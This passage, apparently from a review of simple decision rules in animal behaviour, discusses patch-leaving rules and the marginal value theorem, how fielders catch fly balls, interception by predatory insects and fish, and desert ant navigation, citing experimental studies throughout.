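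The best policy is to leave at time 0.21 with no finds, 0.41 with one, 0.60 with two, 0.79 with three and 0.95 with four. With five or more, the predator should search to the end. Each find therefore extends the search by about a fifth of a unit of time. The log-odds calculation gives a similar figure, ln(8/2)/(8 − 2) = 0.23. Green's departure times get slightly closer together toward the end, when less of the patch is left to search. A predator following the best policy catches 5.10 prey per unit of time, compared with 4.44 for one that searches every patch completely.

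The advantage is larger when prey are more strongly clumped. In one example from Green's 1989 paper, patches contain 5 prey on average but vary widely, and travel takes a tenth of the time needed to search a patch. A forager using the best policy catches 8.07 prey per unit of time, while one that searches every patch completely catches 4.55, or 44 percent less. Green then adds patches half the size, with half as many prey on average. A forager that ignores the difference in size loses only about 1 percent, but one that ignores its finds loses about 43 percent. In this example, learning from experience within a patch matters much more than recognizing the type of patch on arrival.

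Green (1984), in *Stopping rules for optimal foragers*, ranks the giving-up-time rule above searching every patch to the end when patches vary, but below the best rule, which weighs the number of finds against the time spent.

Hutchinson and colleagues measured this gap for a computer fishing game. Each pond held 9.7 fish on average, and each fish had a 0.5 percent chance per second of surfacing. In the clumped ponds, the variance in fish number was 4.4 times that of a Poisson distribution. The researchers simulated millions of pond visits to find the best giving-up time and the best fixed time for each environment, then compared the resulting catch rates with the optimum.

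| Distribution of fish and travel time | Best giving-up time | Best fixed time |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly even, 25 seconds | 88% | 95% |
| Poisson, 25 seconds | 96% | 100% |
| Clumped, 25 seconds | 97% | 90% |
| Clumped, 15 seconds | 97% | 89% |

A forager that remembers only the time since its last catch can therefore get within 3 percent of the optimum in a clumped environment. These figures assume that it uses the best giving-up time, which ranged from 31 to 40 seconds across the four environments.

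In the simulations, some rules also transferred between environments much better than others. The policy that was best for nearly even ponds, which is close to a fixed-number rule, earned only 41 percent of the maximum when the fish were clumped, because a forager following it can wait a long time in a poor pond for fish that are not there. The giving-up time that was best for even ponds earned 97 percent of the maximum in the clumped ones.

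Green is more optimistic about how well optimal rules work outside the environments they suit best. The 1984 paper reports that a rule of the best type for one environment also does quite well in substantially different ones, and Green (1990), in *Can Optimal Foraging Stabilize a Predator-Prey System?*, finds that the rule's exact form matters little when prey are clumped. These results concern changes within a family of rules that suit variable patches. The 41 percent figure comes from using a rule for uniform patches where patches vary widely, so mistaking the kind of environment can hurt performance far more than getting a rule's exact settings wrong.

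### Several rules in one equation

Davidson and El Hady bring several of these rules together in a drift-diffusion model. Neuroscientists use such models to describe how noisy evidence builds up in the brain until it triggers a decision. In the foraging version, a decision variable *x* starts at zero when the animal enters a patch, and the animal leaves when *x* reaches a threshold η. With time in suitable units, *x* changes according to

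d*x* = (α − *r*(*t*)) d*t* + σ d*W*,

where α is a constant drift, *r*(*t*) is the rate at which the animal receives food and σ d*W* is random noise.

Without noise, *x* equals α*T* − *G*(*T*) after a stay of length *T*. In the earlier example, the best stay is 5.73 minutes and the animal eats 32.2 units in that time. It will therefore leave at the best moment if its threshold is

η = 5.73α − 32.2.

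Almost any drift will do, as long as the threshold matches it. The exception is a drift between 3 and about 5.6, which would make *x* cross the threshold too early. Different choices of drift correspond to different rules:

- With α = 0, the threshold is −32.2. Only food moves *x*, so the animal leaves after eating 32.2 units, which is a fixed-number rule.
- With α = 9.4, the threshold is about 21.9. Drift moves *x* toward the threshold and food moves it away, which is an incremental rule.
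- With α = −1.9, the threshold is about −43. Drift and food both move *x* toward the threshold, which is a decremental rule that Davidson and El Hady call robust counting.

If the drift is very large, food hardly affects *x*, and the forager leaves after a nearly fixed time. The giving-up-time rule has no exact equivalent, because finding food never resets *x* to its starting point.

When food flows continuously, all patches are the same and there is no noise, these settings all produce the same departure time, the one the theorem gives. They differ once the patches vary. If a patch starts out 10 percent richer than average and the animal cannot see this on arrival, the theorem's best stay is 6.2 minutes. The incremental setting also gives 6.2 minutes, but the fixed-number setting gives only 4.8, because the animal eats its 32.2 units sooner. If a patch is a third poorer than average, it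 contains less than 32.2 units in total, so an animal with the fixed-number setting never leaves. Robust counting avoids this problem because the drift eventually carries *x* to the threshold anyway.

Davidson and El Hady simulated noisy foragers in two environments. In the first, the initial density of food varied between patches with a standard deviation of 30 percent. The incremental rule came close to the optimum, while foragers using robust counting gained less because they stayed too long on average. In the second environment, every patch held the same amount of food but travel times varied, and the food came in chunks of 8 units, so the best stay yielded about four chunks. Here robust counting did better than the incremental rule.

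The rule even yielded more food than the optimum calculated from the marginal value theorem. The theorem treats food as a continuous flow, whereas an animal that counts chunks of food tends to leave just after finding one and so wastes less time waiting for the next.

The best drift for adjusting the stay to differences in food density is not the best for differences in patch size, so no single setting handles every kind of variation. For size, the best threshold is zero. Because *x* also starts at zero, even slight noise can make the forager leave at the wrong time.

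Experiments most often find that animals stay longer than the theorem predicts, and the model also needs an extra assumption to match this. Davidson and El Hady add a utility function that slows the drift toward departure when food is plentiful, reasoning that a well-fed animal gains little from a higher intake. They added the function to account for long stays, so the fact that it produces them is weak evidence that animals decide this way.

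### Learning the habitat average

The best settings for all of these rules depend on the habitat, so a forager in a changing habitat has to learn them. In 1985, McNamara and Alasdair Houston modeled a forager that learns the average rate of intake while it feeds. A simple way to do this is to track total gain and total time, and use the average rate so far as the threshold for leaving the next patch.

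Errors in the threshold tend to correct themselves, even though the average depends on when the forager has been leaving. In the worked example, a forager that starts with a net threshold of 0.5 units per minute, far below the best value of 2, stays too long in each patch (9.2 minutes) but still earns 1.8 units per minute. If it adopts 1.8 as its new threshold, it stays 6.1 minutes and earns almost exactly 2. A forager that starts with a threshold of 5 leaves after only 2.3 minutes and earns 1.4, but earns 1.97 once it adopts 1.4 as its threshold. Both foragers move toward the optimum without calculating it, because the average is higher than a threshold that is too low and lower than one that is too high. A running average over all patches changes more slowly than this, because old experience still counts. Wajnberg reports that models with learning make predictions similar to the theorem's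 once the forager has visited enough patches.

If the habitat changes, an average over the forager's whole life goes out of date. Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009), in *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior*, use a rule that gives more weight to recent patches, which they trace to later work by McNamara and Houston. The forager leaves when the time it takes to gather one more unit of food exceeds a threshold. After each patch, it updates the threshold by

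new threshold = (1 − *w*) × old threshold + *w* × (travel time + search time)/*k*,

where *k* is the number of units it gathered in the patch and *w* is the weight it gives to the latest experience. A large *w* means a short memory. Experiments with starlings and other animals have found that recent travel times do affect how long a forager stays.

Davidson and El Hady's model also includes a running average, which introduces a small bias. The estimate rises while the animal feeds and falls while it travels, so it is slightly too high when the animal leaves a patch. The simulated foragers therefore leave a little too early, even without noise.

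Eliassen and colleagues simulated 2,000 foragers over a season of 4,000 time steps for each set of conditions and compared learners with foragers whose threshold was genetically fixed. Learning was most valuable when the food supply changed during the season and patches differed widely. But these conditions also make learning difficult, and learners came closest to the best possible performance when the food supply changed little, patches were similar and food arrived predictably. A short memory helped when conditions changed and each patch gave accurate information, while a long memory worked better when patches differed widely.

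When food came in large, unpredictable items, foragers that judged each patch by what they found there could do worse than foragers that left after a fixed time. A long wait without food was often bad luck, and foragers that responded to it left good patches too soon.

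## How closely real foragers follow the marginal value theorem

Animals usually adjust their stays to patch quality and travel time in the direction the marginal value theorem predicts, but their exact departure times match its predictions less closely. *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs, 2001) surveyed 33 studies that tested the theorem's quantitative predictions. Behavior matched the predictions in only 3. Animals mostly stayed too long in 19 studies, mostly left too early in 2, and made both errors about equally often in 2. In the other 7, behavior did not fit the predictions, but the direction of the error was unclear.

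If studies were equally likely to lean toward animals staying too long or leaving too early, at least 19 of 21 would lean toward overstaying in only about one in 9,000 surveys. Nonacs therefore argues that the theorem leaves out something that matters to the animals. The size of the discrepancy varies widely. In one experiment, 11 of 12 starlings left at the predicted time. In another, bluegill sunfish stayed between 4 and 157 percent longer than predicted on average. Nonacs did not check the original researchers' calculations, so some of the discrepancies could come from errors in the predictions.

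### Danger and hunger

Nonacs argues that the theorem uses the wrong currency because it ignores danger and chances to mate. He tested this in a simulation where each patch has 20 hiding places and starts with 4, 8 or 12 prey items. In each time step, the forager searches one hiding place and burns 1 unit of energy. It gains 5 units from each item it finds and starves if its reserves reach zero.

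A predator may also be hiding in the patch, but this becomes less likely the longer the forager has been there unharmed. The risk of death is 10 percent in the first time step but only about 1.4 percent after ten more steps. A forager that moves to another patch faces a 5 percent risk on the way and then the 10 percent risk of the first step there.

Nonacs calculated the best decision for every combination of energy reserves, remaining prey and danger. He then compared 20,000 simulated foragers that followed this policy with others that maximized their rate of energy intake, as the theorem assumes. The table shows the fitness of the rate-maximizers as a percentage of the best achievable fitness.

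| What fitness depends on | Danger falls during the stay | Danger is constant and travel adds none |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 21% | 98% |
| Food for offspring | 78% | 99% |
| Mating | 45% | 91% |

The theorem is therefore a good guide when the forager's movements do not affect its safety, but it can be a very poor one when they do. The best policy was consistently to stay longer than the theorem predicts, which matches the direction of the errors in the survey.

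However, many of the surveyed experiments took place in laboratories without predators. For Nonacs's explanation to hold there, the animals must have been following a rule suited to more dangerous places. Most of the studies also did not report the factors that matter in his model, so we cannot tell from the survey whether animals overstay most where moving is dangerous. Nonacs suggests testing this by comparing desert rodents that are avoiding rattlesnakes, which wait in ambush, with those avoiding owls. The rodents avoiding rattlesnakes should stay longer in each patch, while those avoiding owls should spend more time in hiding.

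Some evidence suggests that hunger affects when animals leave a patch. In one of the surveyed experiments, blue jays overstayed more if the researchers fed them beforehand. In *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons* (2026), Hidalgo-Gadea, Güntürkün and colleagues tracked nine pigeons as they searched for peas hidden in two platforms. Hungrier birds were more likely to leave a platform at any given moment. Both results fit Davidson and El Hady's assumption that well-fed animals gain little from a higher intake. However, the pigeon experiment does not test the theorem, because the birds could keep returning to the same two patches.

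### Measuring a wasp's rule

We can infer little about an animal's rule for leaving a patch from its departure time alone. Wajnberg, Fauvergue and Pons (2000), in *Patch leaving decision rules and the Marginal Value Theorem*, learned more by recording everything that happened during each visit. They studied *Trichogramma brassicae*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs inside moth eggs. Each of 121 wasps visited a single patch of nine moth eggs, of which nine, six, three or none were healthy. Another wasp had already parasitized the rest, which made them nearly worthless.

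The wasps stayed longer on patches with more healthy hosts. Their rate of producing offspring in their last five minutes on a patch did not differ significantly between the four patch types, as the theorem predicts. They left an average of 3.7 healthy hosts in the best patches, so they were not using up every host before leaving.

To find the rule behind these departures, Wajnberg and colleagues fitted a hazard model, which estimates the chance per unit of time that a wasp still on the patch will leave:

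*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) · exp(β₁*z*₁ + β₂*z*₂ + …).

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline tendency to leave after time *t*, each *z* describes the patch or counts one kind of event so far, and each β measures the effect of its *z*. Each event of a given kind multiplies the tendency to leave by *e*^β. Laying an egg in a healthy host multiplied it by 0.78, so four such eggs reduced it to about 37 percent of its previous value. Rejecting a healthy host multiplied it by 1.22, and rejecting a host the wasp had already used multiplied it by 1.07.

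This rule is incremental because laying an egg makes the wasp more likely to stay, and it may work through simple changes in movement. After laying an egg, *Trichogramma* females turn more and walk more slowly, which tends to keep them on the patch. Grima, Haberkern and colleagues (2025) point out in *Foraging as an ethological framework for neuroscience* that searching more locally after a find can produce departure times consistent with the theorem, even if the animal has no internal representation of a patch.

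Wajnberg and colleagues then simulated their experiment 200 times with the measured effects. In 109 of the simulations, the final rates of producing offspring did not differ significantly between patch types. When they reversed the effect of laying an egg, so that each egg made departure more likely, this happened only once. Reversing either rejection effect made little difference. Egg effects stronger than the measured one worked at least about as well.

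This is good evidence that the response to egg-laying helps equalize the final rates, but that response does not fully explain when the wasps leave. They were also 2.85 times as likely to leave a patch with no healthy hosts as one with nine, even after accounting for the recorded events. The simulations included this difference, but the researchers could not identify the cue behind it. The experiment also tested only part of the theorem. Each wasp was on its first patch, so it could not have learned the habitat's average rate from experience, and the experiment could not show whether it left at that rate.

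### Different rules in different species

The wasp *Venturia canescens* appears to use a decremental rule, although Waage based his incremental model on the same species, under its older name *Nemeritis*. *A Count-Down Mechanism for Host Search in the Parasitoid Venturia canescens* (Driessen and colleagues, 1995) reports experiments in which laying an egg shortened the rest of the wasp's visit. It also notes that fallen fruit, a common natural habitat for the hosts, usually contains a single larva, which suits a decremental rule. An incremental rule would suit granaries, where some patches hold many more hosts than others. Driessen and colleagues concluded that Waage's own results do not clearly support an incremental rule in this species.

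Driessen and Bernstein (1999), in *Patch departure mechanisms and optimal host exploitation in an insect parasitoid*, considered whether the wasp might switch to an incremental rule when hosts are abundant, and found that it kept the decremental rule over a wide range of host densities. In their model, which they tested on a separate set of experiments, a stronger host scent makes the wasp less likely to leave at first. Its tendency to leave then grows exponentially with the time since it last laid an egg, and jumps with each egg it lays. In simulations, other rules did better only when travel between patches took much longer than is likely in the field.

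Bees seem to rely on even less information. Hodges (1985) found in *Bumble Bee Foraging* that bumblebee queens usually leave a plant right after a flower with little nectar. *Departure rules used by bees foraging for nectar*, a field study of solitary bees, found that the probability of leaving a plant depended on the nectar in the last two flowers.

Goulson (2000), in *Why do pollinators visit proportionally fewer flowers in large patches?*, compared a simple rule for leaving a patch with the theorem. He measured the rewards that bumblebees obtained in patches with different numbers of flower heads and calculated how many heads they should visit in each. The bees visited a smaller share of the heads in larger patches, as the theorem predicts, but they visited more heads in large patches than it predicts. Goulson closely predicted their behavior by assuming that a bee leaves after finding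 two empty heads in a row.

With this rule, as with the giving-up-time rule, bees stay longer in rich patches. If half the heads are empty, a bee visits six on average before it finds two empty ones in a row. If only a quarter are empty, it visits 20. Goulson's result suggests that some overstaying results from using a crude rule that works well in most patches.

Species can also come close to the theorem's predictions in different ways. In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, Güldener, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2024) gave similar tasks to 52 people and 18 gerbils. The people searched computer displays for targets that earned them money, while the gerbils collected food from two spouts. Rewards became less likely as each patch ran down. The people followed an incremental rule and the gerbils did not, but the gerbils were as sensitive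 to the declining rate of reward as the people who did not overstay.

### Random variation in departure times

The theorem gives a single best departure time for each type of patch, but the same animal leaves identical patches at different times. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, reanalyzed three experiments to find out why. In two computer games, 39 people collected milk and 29 collected berries from patches whose yield fell exponentially. In the third, 8 rats could press a lever for sugar water, receiving a little less each time, or poke their noses into a port to get a fresh patch after a delay. All three groups overstayed on average. The standard deviation of an individual's departure times from one type of patch was typically 20 to 50 percent of the mean.

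Scholey and colleagues propose that foragers leave at random, with a probability that rises as the reward falls. If the current reward is *r*ₙ, the probability of leaving at step *n* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*c* + *Br*ₙ)).

*B* is the weight the forager gives to the current reward, and *c* is a bias that does not depend on reward. The model fitted the data best when each individual had a constant *c* but a higher *B* in poor environments than in rich ones.

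One prediction is that people in the two games should stay longer in rich patches without becoming more variable. In the milk game, the best patches started at 57.5 units and the worst at 32.5, and the yield decayed at a rate of 0.075 per second. A best patch therefore reached any given yield

ln(57.5/32.5)/0.075 = 7.6 seconds

later than a worst patch. As long as very early departures are rare, this moves the whole range of departure times 7.6 seconds later without widening it. The theorem's best departure times differ by the same 7.6 seconds, so a forager using this random rule can adjust correctly to patch quality even if it always tends to leave late. Increasing *B* also delays departures without widening their range. As predicted, people's variability changed little between types of patch or environment, although their average stays did.

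The prediction for the rats is different because their rewards fell by a constant amount with each press. In that case, a higher *B* makes the probability of leaving rise more steeply, so the rats should vary less in poor environments, even though they stay longer there, and they did vary less.

The second prediction is that each forager sets *B* from the average reward rate, ρ, in a consistent way. The formula *B* = λρ^γ fitted all three experiments well, with λ and γ varying between individuals. In the milk game, the simplest version of the formula (γ = −1) fitted best. The probability of leaving then depends on *r*ₙ/ρ, the ratio of the current reward to the average. This is the same comparison as in the theorem, but the forager makes it with some randomness.

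These results show that random choice is enough to explain the variability, but an imprecise threshold could produce much the same pattern. Suppose a forager leaves when the reward drops below some fraction of the average rate, but misjudges this threshold by a random percentage each time. With exponential decay, a 10 percent error shifts departure by the same number of seconds in every patch. With linear decay, the shift is larger in rich environments, where the threshold is higher.

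Scholey and colleagues doubt that uncertainty was important, because it should shrink with experience, yet departures were about as variable late in the experiments as early on. But an animal's perception of time or reward may stay imprecise even with practice. The evidence for constant variability is also modest, since the data were only 2.6 to 3.7 times as likely if variability stayed the same as if it changed.

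### Noise and learning as causes of overstaying

Variability in departure times, whatever its source, can make it better to aim for a longer stay, because leaving too early often lowers the rate of gain more than leaving too late by the same amount. In the earlier worked example, the best stay is 5.7 minutes, which yields 2 units per minute. Leaving 3 minutes early lowers the rate to about 1.6, and leaving 3 minutes late lowers it to about 1.8. A forager that leaves 3 minutes early half the time and 3 minutes late the other half does best by aiming for a stay of about 7 minutes.

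Errors of that size are about half the best stay, near the top of the range that Scholey and colleagues found. If the errors were only a fifth of the best stay, the forager should aim to leave 0.2 minutes late. In this example, noise could justify overstaying by roughly 3 to 20 percent, which is far too little to explain the longest stays of the bluegill sunfish.

Scholey and colleagues suggest instead that foragers overstay because they set *B* too high for the average reward rate. But the researchers estimated *B* from the same departures, so this describes the long stays without explaining them. They also mention other possible causes, including a preference for immediate rewards, which would make an animal reluctant to accept the travel delay.

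Another possibility is that foragers overstay until they have learned what the habitat offers. In *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints* (Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2025), 34 people played a video game in which they searched four areas for boxes of coins. Each area had five boxes, and each box a player opened held one coin fewer than the last one in that area. Over 40 rounds, players came to open fewer boxes in the first area, visit more areas and collect more coins. They were also more likely to leave their second area once they could work out which of the remaining areas were rich.

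Some of this improvement came from skill at the game. The players moved between boxes faster and took less time to leave an area after opening their last box there. Shorter travel time is itself a reason to leave sooner, so the shorter stays alone do not show that the players had learned to judge the areas better.

Practice also does not always stop foragers from overstaying. The people and rats whose data Scholey and colleagues analyzed had all trained on their tasks, and they still overstayed. In Güldener and colleagues' experiment, people who stayed longer in each patch earned less money overall, with correlations of about −0.7 in both laboratories that tested people. The gerbils showed no such relationship, and the length of their stays varied much less between individuals.

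## Catching and intercepting by controlling a visual angle

A fielder running for a fly ball has to keep adjusting until the catch, whereas leaving a patch is a single decision. There is little time to predict where the ball will land, which the fielder would have to do in order to run there and wait. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, plot three balls launched at about 22, 24 and 26 meters per second toward a fielder 45 meters away, which land 5 meters in front of the fielder, at the fielder's feet and 5 meters behind. Their paths barely differ in the first 0.84 seconds, yet in 74 percent of the catches in the experiments, fielders were already running the right way by then.

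Fielders can also reach the ball without knowing where it will land. With the gaze heuristic, a fielder watches the ball, starts running and adjusts speed to keep the angle of gaze above the horizon constant. This works if the ball is already high and coming straight toward the fielder. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer think another rule better describes what people do. The fielder runs so that the ball's image rises at a constant speed on an imaginary upright screen in front of the eye. The image's height is proportional to the tangent of the angle of gaze, so the tangent also increases at a constant rate. Researchers call this rule optical acceleration cancellation because the image does not accelerate.

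### Why the rule works

S. Chapman worked out the geometry in 1968 for a ball without air resistance. Suppose that the ball starts at eye level, returns to eye level after a time *T* and has a constant horizontal speed *v*. Its height above eye level at time *t* is *y* = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A person standing at the landing point is a horizontal distance *x* = *v*(*T* − *t*) from the ball. The tangent of the angle of gaze, α, is therefore

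tan α = *y*/*x* = *gt*/(2*v*),

which grows at a constant rate. If the person stands a distance *d* behind the landing point, *x* is larger by *d*, and

tan α = (*gt*/(2*v*)) · [1 − *d*/(*vT* + *d* − *vt*)].

The tangent now grows more and more slowly and eventually falls, which is a cue for the fielder to run forward. If the fielder stands too far forward, *d* is negative and the tangent grows faster and faster. The table shows the tangent for a hypothetical ball that travels 45 meters in 3 seconds.

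| Time since launch | At the landing point | 5 m too far back | 5 m too far forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 2 s | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 2.5 s | 0.82 | 0.49 | 2.45 |

Chapman also showed that the tangent grows at a constant rate for a fielder who runs at a constant speed and arrives at the same time as the ball.

This result does not hold when there is air resistance, which by one estimate shortens the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40 percent. But Dienes and McLeod (1993), in *How to Catch a Cricket Ball*, showed that the rule generally works whatever the air resistance. The horizontal distance between fielder and ball is always *x* = *y*/tan α. If the fielder keeps tan α growing steadily from a positive value, it is still positive and finite when the ball comes down to eye level. At that moment *y* is zero, so *x* must be zero, and the fielder has reached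 the ball.

This argument does not depend on the shape of the ball's path. It also works for any constant rate of growth, so the fielder can maintain whatever rate the early flight produces. With air resistance, the fielder usually has to vary running speed to keep the rate constant.

The gaze heuristic works for the same reason, but it is a poor guide early in the flight. The fielder in the table who starts 5 meters too far back would have to retreat 12 meters to hold the angle constant from 1 second after launch until the ball peaks half a second later. Even a fielder who waited for the peak would first have to back up by more than 4 meters.

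### Filming fielders

McLeod and Dienes tested the rule on six skilled catchers, including a professional soccer player and a professional-level cricketer. A bowling machine 45 meters away launched about 50 balls at each catcher, at a 45-degree angle and unpredictable speeds. The balls landed up to about 10 meters in front of or behind the catcher. The researchers measured the catcher's position on video every 0.12 seconds and calculated the ball's path from its launch, flight time and distance.

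After about half a second, the fielders started to run and soon reached a speed at which the tangent grew almost steadily. In a sample of 42 catches, its acceleration differed reliably from zero in only 3. The deviations were also too small to matter. In the runs that McLeod and Dienes plotted, they were smaller than the deviation the fielder would have seen on a run that missed the ball by 2 meters.

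The fielders were still running when they made the catch, unless they had only a meter or two to cover. In a second experiment, the machine also launched balls at 64 degrees, which took about 4 seconds to arrive instead of 3. When a fielder had to run 8 to 10 meters for these balls, he ran more slowly and still arrived at the same time as the ball. A fielder who knew the landing point could have used the extra second to get there early and wait.

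One missed catch also fits the rule. A fielder who started backward too slowly saw the tangent keep accelerating, and he kept speeding up, as someone following the rule would, until the ball passed just over his hand.

These results count strongly against the idea that fielders predict the landing point, run there and wait. McLeod and Dienes acknowledge that fielders might know the landing point without using it. Human vision is not very sensitive to acceleration, so what the brain measures is also unclear. A fielder could produce the same runs without tracking the tangent of the angle, by letting the angle rise more slowly as it gets larger.

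### Changing the ball's flight

Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, compared three explanations of how fielders catch a ball: optical acceleration cancellation, running so that the ball's image follows a straight line, and predicting the ball's path. They tested these by changing the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. According to Brown Alumni Magazine's *How to Catch a Fly Ball* (2010), participants wore headsets and ran freely in a space about 12 meters square while the researchers recorded the positions of their heads and gloves. The runs matched optical acceleration cancellation and contradicted the other two explanations.

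Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) reached a different conclusion in *The predictive outfielder* by changing gravity. In their model, a fielder combines visual angles with assumed values for gravity and the ball's size to estimate where and when it will land, and keeps updating these estimates while running. In normal gravity, this fielder's path is almost indistinguishable from that of a fielder who cancels optical acceleration and keeps the ball at a constant horizontal bearing.

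The analysis covered 11 people, who each faced 900 virtual balls launched from 40 meters away. The balls landed 3 meters from the person's starting point in various directions. Gravity was normal, 10 percent weaker or 10 percent stronger. Stronger gravity made people's paths curve more when they ran forward and less when they ran backward. The predictive model reproduced this pattern, but the rule-based model did not, even with additional adjustable parameters.

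This is good evidence that expectations about gravity can influence running, but the task may have encouraged prediction. The ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and participants had to head for where they thought it would land and press a button when it arrived. They got no feedback on their performance. The two experiments also need not conflict, because changing a ball's flight midway is a strong test of whether fielders predict the landing point once and run there, but a weaker test of whether they keep revising the prediction.

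### What the rule costs

Hutchinson and Gigerenzer point out that fielders following either rule miss some balls they could catch by running as fast as possible to the landing point. Without air resistance, a fielder using the better rule would not miss these balls, because the fielder could run at top speed all the way. With air resistance, the required speed varies. Suppose a catch requires an average speed of 6 meters per second, but the rule requires 8 near the end. A fielder with a top speed of 7 will miss the ball, despite being fast enough to reach the landing point in time. In McLeod and Dienes's experiments, fielders did accelerate continuously on the longest runs.

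The rule also requires the fielder to watch the ball, which can mean running backward, and people run more slowly backward than forward. The physicist Peter Brancazio wrote that the best outfielders can turn their backs on the ball, run to the landing point and wait there. These fielders must use some kind of prediction, at least while they look away.

A fielder must also decide whether to attempt a catch. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) conclude in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that people do not base this judgment on optical acceleration cancellation. So even if the rule controls how people run, they must use something else to judge whether they can reach the ball.

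### Holding a constant bearing to prey

Predators can use a similar rule to catch moving prey. If the direction from predator to prey stays constant while the distance between them shrinks, the two must meet. For example, a predator that flies twice as fast as prey crossing its line of sight at a right angle needs to aim 30 degrees ahead of it. The predator can find this course without knowing either speed, by turning whenever the line of sight rotates. In the rule that engineers call proportional navigation,

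turning rate = *N* × rotation rate of the line of sight,

where *N* sets how strongly the predator responds. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer report that bats, birds, fish and insects all keep a constant optical angle to their targets.

Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the flights of robber flies and killer flies in three dimensions in *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller*. Robber flies see their prey against the open sky, while killer flies hunt at closer range against a cluttered background, but the same kind of feedback rule explained both species' flights. *Avoiding obstacles while intercepting a moving target*, a later paper on robber flies, suggests that they can rely entirely on such feedback because they are small and about as maneuverable as their prey.

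Not every pursuit follows this rule. In *Two pursuit strategies for a single sensorimotor control task in blowfly*, Varennes, Krapp and Viollet (2020) found that male blowflies chasing a dummy steered to keep it straight ahead horizontally and at an angle of 23 degrees vertically. Proportional navigation contributed almost nothing to the chase.

### Prediction in dragonflies and trout

Dragonflies catch their prey in 83 to 97 percent of attempts, according to the review *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*. Their flight paths resemble proportional navigation but, according to the review, fit several other guidance rules equally well.

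Matteo Mischiati and colleagues (2015) therefore studied more than the flight path. According to their research institute, HHMI, they put reflective markers on dragonflies and filmed them chasing fruit flies or a bead on a pulley. The dragonflies turned their bodies to line up with the prey's flight path even when the prey flew straight. These turns would have moved the prey's image across the eye, but the dragonflies rotated their heads to keep it centered. They took about 50 milliseconds to react to a change in the prey's course, but their heads compensated for their own turns in about 4 milliseconds. Vision is too slow to guide such a fast response, so the dragonfly must predict the effect of its turn. Mischiati and colleagues concluded that dragonflies also predict the prey's motion and use vision to correct for unexpected movements.

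A path that fits a simple feedback rule can come from a mechanism that makes predictions. In *Interception from a Dragonfly Neural Network Model*, Chance simulated a dragonfly that predicts how its own turns will shift the prey's image, yet its final approach looks very similar to proportional navigation.

Dragonflies also use rules of thumb to choose their prey. Lin and Leonardo (2017) found in *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception* that a perched dragonfly turns its head toward a passing insect and checks whether its apparent size and speed fall within a certain range. It then times its takeoff to when the prey will be overhead. These rules favor catchable prey and give the dragonfly a good starting position, so it mainly has to match the prey's speed and fly upward.

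The clearest test of simple feedback used trout. In *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey*, Martin, Sparks and colleagues (2024) point out that most earlier studies used targets with smooth paths. On such paths, slightly outdated information is almost as good as a forecast, so feedback and forecasting are hard to tell apart. The researchers projected a dark spot above fish in a flow tank and made it swerve as a fish closed in. In 112 trials, the fish came within 1.5 centimeters of the spot about 92 percent of the time.

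Trout respond to a swerve after about 42 milliseconds. In simulations with this delay, proportional navigation performed significantly worse than the fish at every value of *N*. Low values made the simulated fish turn too little after a swerve, and high values made it overcorrect later. A better model predicted both the target's position and the fish's own movement, then turned the fish in proportion to the angle between its heading and the target. Its misses were not significantly larger than those of real fish, and it did best when it predicted about 42 milliseconds ahead, which is enough to make up for the delay but far from planning the whole chase.

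### When the optimal policy looks like a rule

In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) simulated a fielder who plans movements instead of following a heuristic. The fielder sees the ball imprecisely, reacts with a delay and has an internal model of the ball's flight. At each step, the fielder plans the movements with the lowest total penalty, makes the first one and plans again. The penalty increases with the expected distance from the ball at landing, uncertainty about positions and the effort of running.

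In one simulation, a ball flew 15 meters in 3 seconds and the fielder started about 6 meters from the landing point. The tangent of the angle of gaze grew almost steadily, and the ball's bearing stayed within about 5 degrees of constant. The run also matched two other proposed catching rules about as closely as people's runs do in experiments, even though the simulation included no instruction to control any of these angles.

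Belousov and colleagues conclude that apparent rules of thumb in catching are solutions to an optimization problem. But a fielder who only controls an angle can run almost exactly like one who optimizes, so people's runs are weak evidence for either mechanism. The result also depends on what the model penalizes. For example, they added a penalty for uncertainty during the flight, which gives the simulated fielder a reason to keep watching the ball.

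The two mechanisms lead to different runs when the fielder cannot reach the ball by running backward or sideways. The simulated fielder then turns away, sprints toward the predicted landing point and looks back at the ball later, and none of the proposed rules describes this run. In a simulation of this kind, the best policy was to rely on prediction alone when predictions were reliable and reactions were slow, and to look back at the ball several times on the way when predictions were less reliable.

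## Matched filters and shortcuts in insect navigation

A predator can hold a constant bearing only while it sees its prey, but a desert ant on its way home usually cannot see its nest, a small hole in the ground that may be more than 100 meters away. Ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* search the Sahara for dead insects and lay no scent trails. One species, *Cataglyphis fortis*, lives on salt pans with almost no landmarks. When an ant finds food after a winding search, it runs straight home. If an experimenter moves the ant before it sets off, it runs the same distance in the same compass direction as it would have from the food, then searches for its nest in the wrong place (Wehner, Michel and Antonsen, 1996, *Visual navigation in insects*).

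The ant relies on path integration, a running estimate of the distance and direction home that it updates as it walks. This requires a compass, a measure of distance and a way to combine the two.

### A compass built into the eye

The biologist Rüdiger Wehner used the term "matched filter" for a sense organ whose layout reflects the regularity in the world that a task depends on, which leaves the brain little to compute. His main example was the polarized-light compass of bees and ants.

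Sunlight scattered by the atmosphere vibrates mostly in one direction, which varies across the sky. The pattern is symmetrical about the solar meridian, the line that runs from the horizon up through the sun and overhead. An insect that knew this pattern could calculate the sun's position from any patch of blue sky. According to *Desert ant navigation* (Wehner, 2003), researchers in the 1970s generally assumed that insects did something like this.

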